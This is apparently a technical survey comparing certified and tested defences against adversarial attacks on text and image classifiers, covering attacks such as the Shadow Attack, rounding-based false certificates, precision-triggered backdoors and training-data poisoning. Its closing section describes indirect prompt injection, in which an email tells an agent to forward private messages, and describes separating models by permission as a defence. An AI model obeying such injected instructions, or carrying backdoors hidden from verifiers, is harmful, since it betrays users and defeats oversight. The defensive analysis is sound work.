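Certified training can also make a network better at resisting attacks. De Palma and colleagues studied adversarial training with single-step attacks, which takes little compute but can fail suddenly. When it fails, the network still withstands the single-step attack, but its accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to almost zero. Testing only with the training attack would not reveal the failure, because accuracy under that attack stays high.

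Adding an interval loss prevented this in several experiments. A wide output interval means that small changes to the input could have large effects, so limiting its width discourages the abrupt behaviour that one-step attacks miss. De Palma and colleagues also tried ForwAbs, a penalty that takes less computation and uses the absolute values of the weights to compute an upper limit on the interval's width. On CIFAR-10 at 24/255, ForwAbs raised a seven-layer network's average accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.2% to 14.4%.

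At large radii, plain IBP with a long training schedule even beat PGD training with ten attack steps. The table gives percentages averaged over five runs with the seven-layer network.

| Dataset and radius | PGD, under attack | IBP, under attack | IBP, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.1 | 29.4 | 29.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 21.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 24/255 | 15.1 | 16.7 | 16.6 |
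| CIFAR-100, 24/255 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 |

At 24/255 on CIFAR-10, IBP's certified accuracy is higher than the PGD network's accuracy under attack. A stronger attack could not reverse that ranking on the tested images. The difference also exceeds the variation between runs, unlike the 0.6-point lead at 16/255. Both scores are poor, however, since guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time. On CIFAR-100, PGD training still scored higher.

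These results complicate the earlier finding that the gap grows with the size of the allowed change. De Bartolomeis and colleagues showed this mainly for COAP and for limits on the total length of a change. With per-pixel limits, adversarial training becomes weak at large radii, and IBP can overtake it. De Palma and colleagues note similar cases in an appendix to the 2023 comparison, although the training schedules there differed between methods.

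### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Results for the same method can differ greatly between studies. De Palma and colleagues' IBP network is 10.7 points less accurate under attack at 8/255 than their PGD-trained network. In CTBENCH, with the same architecture, dataset and radius, the gap is less than half a point, because IBP scored six points higher and PGD four points lower. The studies trained and tuned their networks differently, so neither gap can be attributed to the methods alone.

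Melis and colleagues report that their method, AD-CERT, beats CC-DIST, which also learns from a teacher, by up to 5.4 points in certified accuracy. That figure comes from their own retraining of CC-DIST, which reached 59.8% certified accuracy at 2/255. The published CC-DIST score is 64.6%, only half a point below AD-CERT.

Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should compare methods by their trade-off curves instead of by single configurations. Certified training has settings that exchange clean accuracy for certified accuracy, such as the weight on the IBP loss, so each method can produce a range of results. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The configurations that no other dominates form the method's trade-off curve, called the Pareto front.

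These curves come from an automatic search over all the important settings at once, including the learning rate, the length of each training phase and the radius used in training. For each method and radius, the search trained 300 networks, and a fast verifier estimated their certified accuracy. Branch and bound then checked the best networks. The table shows some of the improvements over published configurations of the same method. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

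| Dataset and radius | Method | Published | Retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.8 / 52.9 | 71.4 / 55.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.6 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.2 / 62.8 | 82.0 / 64.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.5 / 35.3 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 28.9 / 20.5 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 36.0 / 27.7 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

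Retuning raised the accuracy of older methods enough to erase some of the apparent progress. On Tiny ImageNet, the retuned MTL-IBP network certified more images than AD-CERT, which had 28.2% certified accuracy and 40.1% clean accuracy. The best method also depended on the desired balance between clean and certified accuracy. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, SABR was best for high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for the highest certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined Pareto front, and plain IBP was among the best when clean accuracy mattered more.

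The retuned figures are somewhat too high because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings using the test images, as is common practice. When they used separate validation images instead, every curve at 2/255 was worse. They also trained each configuration only once during the search, which favours lucky runs. Repeated runs varied by up to half a point, too little to explain the larger gains in the table.

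Zhou and colleagues compare DNE with a single IBP configuration per network, from 2019, which is the weakness that trade-off curves are meant to correct. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, retuning raised IBP's clean accuracy by 4.6 points and its certified accuracy by 2.7. Similar gains on IMDB would remove nearly all of DNE's 4.8-point lead in clean accuracy with the CNN, and about half of its 4.9-point lead under the filtered genetic attack. They would leave most of its 19.6-point lead with the LSTM. Text networks may respond differently to tuning, but Wang and colleagues' retrained CNN suggests that the 2019 configuration could also have been improved.

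A fairer test would train IBP with several weights on the bound, and DNE with several weights for the synonyms of synonyms. Plotting accuracy under attack against clean accuracy would show whether DNE leads along the whole curve or only near the published settings. IBP would also have a curve for certified accuracy, but DNE would not. Zhou and colleagues' 2020 and 2021 results for the IMDB CNN already give two points on DNE's curve. The 2020 version had higher clean accuracy, while the 2021 version had higher accuracy under the unfiltered genetic attack.

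## What a certificate leaves uncovered

The certified accuracies in these comparisons are counts of individual certificates, and each certificate is a proof of one narrow statement. For a classifier $f$, an input $x$ and the set $B(x)$ of its allowed versions, the statement is

$$f(\tilde{x}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \tilde{x} \in B(x)$$

A certificate shows that a model's prediction stays the same for every input in a given set. It does not take the correct label into account, so the prediction may still be wrong. The prediction may also change for inputs outside the set. Certificates based on random sampling also have a small chance of being false.

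### Stable predictions can be wrong

Certified accuracy takes the correct label into account, because researchers calculate it on a test set with known labels. Jia and colleagues calculated their figure of 74.2% on 1,000 film reviews, so it should hold approximately for similar reviews but is weak evidence about restaurant reviews.

An operator who certifies a model's prediction on a new review does not know the review's true label, so they cannot tell from the certificate whether the prediction is correct. Xie and Alanwar's LSTM predicted the same label for every review, and its predictions were provably stable on all of them, but 52.6% were wrong.

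A dishonest supplier might also exploit a known test set. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) shows this for a different kind of certificate, a cryptographic proof that a model has passed an audit. One of its attacks produced a model that could pass an audit requiring 99% accuracy but scored 30% on new samples from the same distribution. A robustness certificate computed for each new input would avoid this problem, but a certified accuracy quoted by the supplier might not.

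A certificate on a new input is still useful. Suppose an attacker may change an image by a distance of at most $r$, and the operator certifies the received image at radius $r$. The original image then lies inside the certified region, where the classifier gives every image the same label, so the attack has not changed the prediction. That prediction is correct if the prediction for the original was correct. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes certificates as a signal that a prediction can be trusted within the stated threat model.

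This argument works for images because distance is the same in both directions, but synonym lists need not be symmetric. "Comical" may be one of the eight nearest neighbours of "funny" even if "funny" is not one of the eight nearest to "comical". Jia and colleagues define the allowed substitutions relative to the original review, so a certificate calculated on an altered review may not cover the review the attacker started from. An operator could fix this by making the lists symmetric, though this would make the boxes larger.

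*MRCert* (2026) studies attacks that cover part of an image with a patch, and it distinguishes between certifying untouched images and certifying images that already contain a patch. One of the defences it tests can do only the first. Even a defence that can do both may certify a wrong prediction if the classifier was wrong about the original image.

### Changes outside the synonym lists

Jia and colleagues' proof covers only the word substitutions on their lists. Of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, 24,389 have no listed substitutes, so the proof assumes that an attacker leaves those words unchanged. The other words have at most eight substitutes each. The proof also doesn't cover paraphrases, such as "save your money" for "nobody should pay to see this". Jia and colleagues thought that IBP could in principle handle typing errors, but they left insertions and deletions to future work.

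DNE depends on the same assumption about synonyms. Zhou and colleagues assume that a listed substitute is unlikely to change a sentence's meaning, and that the meaning stays the same throughout the hull, where most points are not words. If a listed substitute reverses a review's verdict, both methods train the network to ignore a word that should change its prediction. IBP may then certify the resulting error. An attacker who uses substitutes outside the lists can also hurt DNE, which scored lower on benchmarks when the lists were mismatched.

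Zhang and colleagues tested how SAFER, whose certificates cover only substitutions, handles other changes. They collected altered texts that had fooled an undefended network and ran SAFER on them. On average, it classified 80.0% of the reordered texts correctly, 71.8% of those with inserted synonyms and 66.8% of those with deleted words, although it could certify none of them. A defence may therefore still work against changes it cannot certify. But the attacks had targeted a different network, so an attack designed for SAFER would probably have succeeded more often.

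CISS, which also certifies only substitutions, did much worse on IMDB, with accuracy between 24.8% and 33.0% on the reordered, lengthened and shortened reviews. In the same study, CISS had certified accuracies of 82% to 85% on unaltered IMDB reviews, so high certified accuracy did not predict good performance outside the certified set.

These other changes can be as subtle as substitutions. Zhang and colleagues used a 2023 version of ChatGPT to judge whether the altered texts were similar in meaning to the originals. Averaged over three datasets, it rated 83% of the texts with inserted synonyms as similar, and 74% of those with TextFooler's substitutions. A language model of that age is an imperfect judge, but an attacker who cannot succeed by replacing words may well succeed by adding some.

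### Images that are wrong and certified

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, designed an attack that makes a classifier mislabel an image and certify the wrong label. Their Shadow Attack makes changes that are much larger than the certificate covers but still hard to notice. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $\bar{y}$, it searches for the change $\delta$ that maximises

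$$-L(x+\delta,\ \bar{y}) \;-\; \lambda_c\, C(\delta) \;-\; \lambda_{tv}\, TV(\delta) \;-\; \lambda_s\, D(\delta)$$

The loss $L$ is small when the classifier gives the wrong label and has a strong certificate for it. The other terms penalise visible changes. $C$ measures the overall shift in colour, $TV$ measures abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and $D$ measures differences between the changes to red, green and blue. The weights $\lambda$ set the balance between the terms. The result is usually a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas. The attack tries several wrong labels and keeps the best result.

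Ghiasi and colleagues tested the attack on networks that other researchers had trained with CROWN-IBP for CIFAR-10. For these networks, $L$ was the interval loss from training, so the attack looked for images on which the proof would succeed with the wrong label. The table compares certificates for correct labels on natural images with certificates for wrong labels on attacked images, as average percentages calculated from the published error rates.

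| Certified change and networks | Natural images: correct and certified | Attacked images: wrong and certified |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255, nine small networks | 42.5 | 46.1 |
| 2/255, eight large networks | 46.1 | 50.2 |
| 8/255, nine small networks | 27.9 | 33.1 |
| 8/255, eight large networks | 28.8 | 32.7 |

In all four groups, the attack obtained certificates for wrong labels more often than natural images received them for correct ones. The paper's text gives a success rate of roughly 15% at 2/255, but its results table implies about half.

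The attack also worked on randomised smoothing. With noise of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the average certified radius was 0.65 for attacked images and 0.47 for natural ones. On ImageNet with the same noise, the average was 0.38 for attacked images and 0.61 for natural ones, although the attack tried only ten wrong labels there. An operator therefore can't rely on a small certified radius to identify attacked images.

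None of this contradicts the proofs. The certificate for an attacked image covers the region around that image, and the original lies outside it. Suppose the original has certified radius $r_1$, the attacked image has certified radius $r_2$, and their labels differ. The two regions cannot overlap, because an image in both would need two labels. The change must therefore satisfy

$$\|\delta\| > r_1 + r_2$$

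In one of Ghiasi and colleagues' ImageNet examples, the radii are 0.13 and 0.24, so the change must be longer than 0.37, which is a weak restriction. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image alters each value by less than one of its 256 levels. An attacker can go far beyond the certified radius before most people would notice.

*Certified but Fooled* (2026) later made the changes harder to see, concentrating them in particular regions of an image, and obtained larger certified radii for the wrong label than for the original one. It reports imperceptible changes that defeat state-of-the-art certified defences on ImageNet.

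### When rounding breaks the proof

Unlike the Shadow Attack, rounding can make a certificate false. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after almost every step. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for images where this difference changes the label. They darkened an image until a verifier could only just prove it robust, found the allowed version closest to changing the label, and adjusted its pixels by tiny random amounts. Across 64 images and five implementations of the network's arithmetic, they found a counterexample to the verifier's proof in 82 of the 320 cases.

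That verifier is designed to give exact answers, so it has no margin for rounding error. CROWN, whose bounds are looser, certified 29 of the 32 original handwritten digits but none of the darkened versions, so it issued no false certificates for them. Jia and Rinard could still get a false certificate from CROWN by building the network themselves.

The order of calculations also matters. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, computing $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ from left to right gives 0, because $2^{53} + 1$ rounds back to $2^{53}$, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that interval bound propagation (IBP) with careful rounding is sound if it follows the same order as the deployed network. If the order is unknown or varies, as it often does on parallel hardware, the network's real output can fall outside the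 IBP range.

Differences in computer arithmetic can hide backdoors in a digit classifier. One backdoored version scored 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. None of the ten verifier set-ups tested reliably detected a backdoor that was triggered only at a precision different from the verifier's own.

The danger seems much smaller for untampered networks. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied a certifier that bounds how sharply a network's output can change. On three normally trained image networks, a search found no false certificates for test images at the usual radii. Counterexamples appeared only for changes of about two millionths or less.

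Murray then added a huge constant inside each network and subtracted its effect at the output. With exact arithmetic this would change almost nothing, but on a computer the rounding errors became about a million times larger. The search now refuted between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates, while test accuracy fell by less than two points. Murray also provides a certifier that accounts for rounding. It rejected every refuted certificate and, except on CIFAR-10, reduced certified accuracy only slightly.

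Rounding error is mainly a concern for anyone who accepts a network from an untrusted source. Certificates against word substitution are probably less exposed to it than those for image classification, because an attacker must choose whole words and cannot adjust an input by a millionth. Requiring the certified score to exceed zero by a small margin would probably prevent most accidental errors, but Jia and Rinard warn that this is not a guarantee.

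### Does certification make a system secure?

In the position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) first object that a certificate can establish that no change of label is nearby, but cannot distinguish a clean input from one that an attacker has already moved past the decision boundary. They call this "the paradox of detection without distinction". They also object that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that users may expect more from the word "guaranteed" than the proofs provide.

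*Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses the certificates themselves to find small adversarial changes. While the label is still correct, each certificate gives a distance within which searching is pointless, so the attack jumps beyond it. Once the label has changed, the certificate for the wrong label shows how far the attack can move back towards the original input while keeping the label wrong. The attack found the smallest change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the changes by more than 10%. The researchers recommend keeping certificates secret.

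The first objection is correct, and the Shadow Attack shows that it matters in practice. It applies to using certificates as evidence that a label is right, and does not challenge the proofs. The attack in *Et Tu Certifications* also has to go outside the certified region, so it cannot push accuracy below the certified figure.

The position paper appears to have no published reply, but other work defends certificates against this kind of criticism. Zhang and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can break empirical defences, while a guarantee also covers unseen attacks. Apart from rounding errors, every attack that keeps to the listed substitutions will fail on the reviews that Jia and colleagues certified, including any attack invented later. Jia and colleagues call such robustness necessary but not sufficient for understanding language.

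Testing a defence leaves it uncertain whether attackers will keep to the expected changes and whether the test found the worst of those changes. A certificate removes only the second uncertainty. Paraphrases, insertions and unlisted synonyms all fall outside the expected changes, so they are a reason to prefer DNE to IBP only if tests show that DNE handles them better. They do, however, limit the value of the proof. If an attacker can insert a few words as easily as replace them, a proof against replacement may do little more than make the attacker switch to insertion.

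## How to choose between a tested and a proven defence

DNE's higher clean accuracy helps on every ordinary review, while IBP's certificates help only when somebody attacks. If attacks are rare, DNE can misclassify most attacked reviews and still make fewer mistakes overall. But IBP becomes the better choice if attacks are common and DNE's accuracy under attack is modestly lower than its tested score. A short calculation shows when each defence makes fewer mistakes.

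### A break-even rule

Take the CNNs from the IMDB comparison. Zhou and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 84.4% with DNE and 79.6% with IBP, and Jia and colleagues certified 74.2% for IBP. Let $q$ be the share of reviews that attackers alter. Let $r$ be DNE's unknown robust accuracy, in percent, for the same synonym sets that the certificates cover. Assume that attackers pick reviews at random and always find a harmful version if one exists. The average accuracies are then

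$$A_{\text{DNE}} = 84.4\,(1-q) + r\,q, \qquad A_{\text{IBP}} \ge 79.6\,(1-q) + 74.2\,q$$

and DNE beats IBP's guaranteed average if

$$r > 74.2 - 4.8\,\frac{1-q}{q}$$

The fraction is the number of ordinary reviews per altered review. If attackers alter one review in ten, that number is nine. DNE gains 4.8 points on each of the nine ordinary reviews, or 43.2 in total, so it breaks even overall if it is 43.2 points worse on the altered one.

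The result depends on which accuracy figures are used. Jia and colleagues measured about 81% clean accuracy for their own IBP-trained CNN, which would cut DNE's lead to 3.4 points. But an operator would pick the best network for each method, and DNE's best is the LSTM, with 87.5% clean accuracy. The table gives the lowest $r$, in percent, at which DNE breaks even.

| Share of reviews altered | DNE's CNN against IBP's CNN | The same, with 81% clean accuracy for IBP | DNE's LSTM against IBP's CNN |
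|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74.2 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| Half | 69.4 | 70.8 | 66.3 |
| One in five | 55.0 | 60.6 | 42.6 |
| One in ten | 31.0 | 43.6 | 3.1 |
| DNE leads even if every attack succeeds | below 6.1% | below 4.4% | below 9.6% |

IBP's true robust accuracy could be as high as 75.0%, its score under attack. At that accuracy, the thresholds in the first four rows would be 0.8 points higher.

### How far DNE's score could fall

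The genetic attack left DNE's CNN with 79.9% accuracy, so $r$ is at most 79.9%. If attackers alter half of all reviews, a better attack would have to lower that accuracy by another 10.5 points to erase DNE's advantage, which means causing errors on about one in eight of the reviews the model still classified correctly under the genetic attack. If attackers alter one review in ten, the attack would have to lower accuracy by 48.9 points. The largest overestimate in Huang and colleagues' exhaustive check of short texts was 49 points, so even an error that large would leave the two defences about level.

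An operator who is unsure about $r$ can use its expected value, because average accuracy rises in proportion to $r$. Suppose the operator thinks there is an 80% chance that $r$ is 76 and a 20% chance that a clever attack would lower it to 40. The expected value is 68.8, so DNE is the better choice if attackers alter less than about 47% of reviews.

The rule also depends on which version of IBP the operator can get. In 2023, Wang, Yang and colleagues trained an IBP network with 84.8% certified accuracy and at least 86.1% clean accuracy. If the synonym sets match, this network beats DNE's CNN whatever share of reviews attackers alter. Even if we accept the 82.8% that DNE's LSTM scored under the unfiltered genetic attack as its true accuracy under attack, the LSTM would lead only if attackers altered less than about 41% of reviews.

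### When a successful attack costs more than an ordinary mistake

An attacker usually goes after the mistakes that do the most damage. If an error on an attacked input costs $c$ times as much as an ordinary error, then $q/(1-q)$ in the rule becomes $cq/(1-q)$:

$$r > 74.2 - 4.8\,\frac{1-q}{c\,q}$$

Suppose attackers alter one review in a hundred. If a successful attack does the same harm as an ordinary error, DNE is the better choice whatever its robustness. If it does ten times as much harm, $r$ must exceed 26.7 for DNE to remain better, and if it does a hundred times as much, $r$ must exceed 69.4. Rare attacks can therefore affect the choice as much as frequent attacks that do less harm.

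A successful attack can also do less harm than an ordinary error. Blocking a customer's order as spam may do more harm than letting one advertisement through. In that case $c$ is below 1, and clean accuracy matters more.

### Where an average misleads

The rule assumes that attackers choose reviews at random, but a real attacker can look for one that the defence gets wrong. A spammer who has ten different drafts and needs only one to get through would probably beat either defence. If DNE's 79.9% is accurate and the drafts are independent, DNE has an 11% chance of stopping all ten. The chance for IBP is 5%, counting only certified predictions.

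The attack rate can also rise when a defence fails. NIST notes that testing before release can rule out many attacks and raise the effort needed above what attackers are willing to make. Publishing an easy attack has the opposite effect. If attackers alter 5% of reviews, DNE's CNN leads regardless of $r$. Suppose a new attack then lowers $r$ to 50 and works so well that the share of altered reviews grows to 30%. The break-even point is now 63.0, well above DNE's 50.

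Attacks may also improve gradually. Suppose attackers alter half of all reviews and $r$ falls from 79.9 by five points a year. DNE drops below the break-even point after about two years, but its early lead keeps its average accuracy since release ahead for about four. The decline would matter to an operator who expects to keep the model for ten years, but not to one who replaces it every two.

Averages are of little use to an operator who cannot accept a single failure. A defence that resists 99.9% of attacks will probably fail at least once in a thousand attempts. A certified accuracy of 74.2% is also insufficient, since it leaves about a quarter of inputs without a guarantee. The operator needs a certificate for the particular input, or a proof that covers every input the system can receive.

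### A filter that its operator can retrain

Spam and content filters are the strongest case for a tested defence, because the operator can watch for new attacks and retrain to fix weaknesses. Suppose attackers alter half of all messages, the accuracies match those of the IMDB CNNs, and new attacks cut $r$ to 20 for a tenth of the time, until the operator retrains. The average $r$ is then 73.9, still above the break-even point of 69.4. This assumes the operator finds out about the failures, for instance through user reports.

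Attackers of real filters also make changes that synonym certificates do not cover. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector was uncertain about and had sent to security analysts, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as cropping, masking or blurring images, rather than optimisation. A tester can try such tricks as soon as they appear, without first defining mathematically every form they could take.

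The 100 pages are 2.2% of those the detector was uncertain about. The share in all traffic could be different, because the study did not count pages that the detector classified with confidence. If 2.2% were the overall attack rate and the accuracies were those of the IMDB CNNs, DNE would be the better choice for any value of $r$ as long as a successful attack did less than about three times as much harm as an ordinary error. If it did ten times as much harm, $r$ would have to exceed 52.6 for DNE to be the better choice.

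Testing also works with any model, including large ones such as BERT. A defence without a proof will not necessarily fail soon. NIST names three classes of defence that have shown resilience: randomised smoothing, formal verification and adversarial training, the last of which comes with no guarantee.

Retraining creates its own risk, because attackers may supply some of the new training data. In one early attack that NIST describes, researchers added spam to a filter's training data. The spam contained long runs of words from legitimate email, and the filter then blocked more legitimate messages. Neither DNE's attack score nor IBP's certificate covers this kind of attack, known as poisoning. Operators can usually detect it by monitoring ordinary accuracy, but the damaged filter may already be in use by the time they do. One precaution is to leave out any new training example that lowers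 the model's accuracy.

For most filters, a tested defence is therefore the sensible default. The case for IBP is stronger if attackers mostly swap synonyms, or if a newer IBP-trained network can match the tested defence's clean accuracy.

### A safety-critical component that is hard to update

The case for a proven defence is strongest when a component must stay in service for years without changes, because attackers have time to study it and the operator cannot respond quickly. Wang and colleagues, who developed WordDP, warn that adaptive attacks may yet break DNE and similar methods, because researchers have evaluated them only by experiment. Attacks have broken image defences before, which supports their concern.

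DNE also needs a higher $r$ when successful attacks do more harm. Suppose attackers alter one input in a thousand and a successful attack does a thousand times as much harm as an ordinary error. DNE then needs an $r$ above 69.4, the same as when attackers alter half of all reviews and both kinds of error do equal harm. As the harm from a successful attack grows further, DNE's lead in clean accuracy matters less and the threshold approaches 74.2.

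But the rule only ranks the two defences, and both may be unsuitable. A component that misclassifies a fifth of ordinary inputs is unfit for a safety-critical role, however it was trained.

Proof is more realistic for a small network with few inputs. The ISO/IEC standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) distinguishes local properties from global ones. A local property concerns variations of one example. For instance, a network should still recognise a particular car when the photograph is rotated by up to five degrees. A global property holds for all possible inputs.

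The standard gives aircraft collision avoidance as an example of a system suited to global properties. The system's inputs have a physical meaning, so engineers can state which values are valid and what the network must do with them. Nobody can describe all valid film reviews in that way, so the certificates for word substitution are local, and each new review needs its own.

Even where a global proof is possible, it may be expensive. According to NIST, engineers in avionics and cryptography have long used formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system meets its specification, but mainly where regulations require them. Their high cost has kept them from spreading. Verification methods for neural networks also support only some types of calculation.

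### Using certificates and tests together

An operator can calculate a certificate for each review as it arrives and send the uncertified ones to a person. With the IMDB figures, the IBP-trained network would classify about 796 of every 1,000 ordinary reviews correctly and certify 742 of those. It would misclassify the other 204 and might certify some of them too, so a person would receive between 54 and 258 reviews. The substitutions covered by the certificates could not change the labels of the remaining reviews, but some of those labels might already be wrong.

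This does not require the operator to recognise attacks, which is difficult. NIST cites a result by Tramèr that building a detector for adversarial examples is as hard as building a robust classifier.

An attacker may still be able to overload the human reviewers without changing any labels. A certificate for the original review guarantees the label of every altered version, but an altered version may not receive its own certificate, because its words have different synonyms. Attackers could then send large numbers of these uncertified reviews to the human queue.

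For images, a simple solution is to certify the original at twice the attack radius. If an attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, the IBP box of radius $\epsilon$ around the altered image lies inside the box of radius $2\epsilon$ around the original. A box inside another never gives wider output ranges, so if IBP certifies the original at $2\epsilon$, it also certifies every altered version at $\epsilon$. The drawback is that fewer images can be certified at the larger radius.

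For text, the synonym lists can serve the same purpose. Wang and colleagues assume that every word in a synonym set has that same set as its synonyms. If IBP used such lists without a context filter, the original and the altered review would have identical boxes, and so the same certificate. Jia and colleagues' lists do not have this property, and merging them would put "good" and "bad" in the same set. Someone would have to divide the vocabulary into small groups, which would leave out some synonyms.

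With lists like these, an operator could also combine the two defences by using IBP's label for certified reviews and DNE's for the others. Substitutions could not change which network's label is used, so the certified predictions would keep their guarantee. DNE would label the reviews on which IBP is weakest. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Jia and colleagues tested this combination, and the different lists would change the certified share from 74.2%.

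It may also be enough to certify only the filter's decisions on spam. Spammers want the filter to accept spam, and have less reason to make it reject other people's legitimate messages. The operator could apply the IBP training loss only to spam and train normally on everything else. This might preserve more clean accuracy than protecting both labels, but the network could reduce the IBP loss by classifying everything as spam, so the operator would have to check the false alarm rate.

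Certificates are also useful during development because they take seconds to compute, while the genetic attack takes hours. A developer could recertify the network after every update and run the slow attacks only for major releases.

### Reporting the results

A buyer can apply the break-even rule only if the supplier reports clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy for the same inputs and allowed changes. For an uncertified defence, the supplier should report certified accuracy as "none". The supplier should also describe the attack, including whether it was adaptive and how it handled any randomness.

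ISO/IEC sets similar conditions for comparing the stability of two networks, meaning how far their outputs stay the same when the inputs change. The networks must perform the same task, and the comparison must use the same range of inputs and prove the same objective for both. Many published comparisons of certified text defences would not meet these conditions, because they use different synonym lists.

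NIST recommends plotting defences on a graph with accuracy on one axis and robustness on the other, much like the trade-off curves for image classifiers. The choice of robustness measure can change how two defences compare. DNE looks like an improvement on the 2019 version of IBP when robustness is measured as accuracy under attack, but its certified accuracy is zero, so on that measure choosing between the two means trading accuracy against certified robustness.

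### What standards and law require

None of the main documents recommends always choosing a proven defence over a tested one. In its 2025 report, NIST deliberately leaves open how organisations should decide whether to use AI systems, given the known attacks and the limits of the defences. NIST considers adversarial testing useful, but warns that organisations relying on models in high-stakes settings may need other measures too.

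ISO/IEC's standard puts more weight on proof. It says that statistical analysis can demonstrate robustness but that proving it takes formal analysis, and it describes the two as complementary. For any neural network decision, including classification, it recommends checking whether the decision holds across a whole range of inputs, not just for a set of examples. Unlike an attack score, an IBP certificate can provide this check for the allowed versions of one review. But the standard is a guide for developers who use formal methods, and it says these methods can be hard to scale.

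Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". It does not mention proofs or set a minimum score, so a well-tested defence could probably satisfy it. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not mention robustness there, so a provider might comply with that requirement by publishing clean accuracy alone.

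The article also allows backup or fail-safe plans as a way to achieve robustness. For an operator who combines defences, passing uncertified inputs to a person could be one such plan. Systems that keep learning after release must limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This would matter for a filter that retrains on its own decisions.

The legal analysis *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also separates adversarial robustness from robustness to natural changes, such as shifts in the kind of data a system receives. A certificate against synonym substitution provides almost no evidence of robustness to such changes.

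In June 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the stand-alone systems. An ordinary spam filter or film-review classifier would probably fall outside that group.

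Aviation has a long tradition of formal certification, but its rules for machine learning are unfinished. In response to the AI Act, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering systems that assist people or work with them. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt the framework to each area of aviation. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were still writing a joint industry guideline for machine learning in aircraft systems, which they hoped to publish in June 2026.

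It is still unclear what evidence will be enough to approve machine-learning applications in aviation. In the background to a research project on such approvals, EASA said that developers still needed efficient and practical ways to show compliance. The American report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) also describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems, including collision-avoidance systems, with confidence.

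### Guarantees from the design of a system

Even if nobody can prove enough about a model, its operator may be able to limit what the model can do. Such limits matter especially for agents, which are programs that repeatedly prompt a language model, carry out the actions it selects and give it the results. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read, a technique called indirect prompt injection. For example, an email might tell an assistant to forward private messages to a stranger.

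Current defences do not stop every such attack, so NIST suggests designing agents on the assumption that some will succeed. Designers can use several models with different permissions, or let a model handle untrusted material only through a well-defined interface.

An assistant that schedules meetings can be built from two models. One reads incoming emails but has no tools, and ordinary software accepts only a date and time from it. The other can use the calendar but never sees the emails. If the software enforces this separation correctly, no wording in an email can make the assistant forward a file. An attacker might still get it to book the wrong date, because the guarantee covers the actions the assistant can take and not the accuracy of its answers.

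The restriction also makes the assistant less useful, because it can no longer follow legitimate instructions in an email, such as a colleague's request to send the latest draft. NIST does not quantify this loss, but an operator could measure it by running the same ordinary tasks with and without the restriction.

The break-even rule then applies to the agent too. Suppose the restriction prevents every harmful action but lowers the share of ordinary tasks completed by 10 points. If attackers target one task in a hundred, and a harmful action is a hundred times as bad as a failed task, the unrestricted agent would have to resist more than 90.1% of attacks to be the better choice. If a harmful action is a thousand times as bad, the unrestricted agent would have to resist more than 99%.
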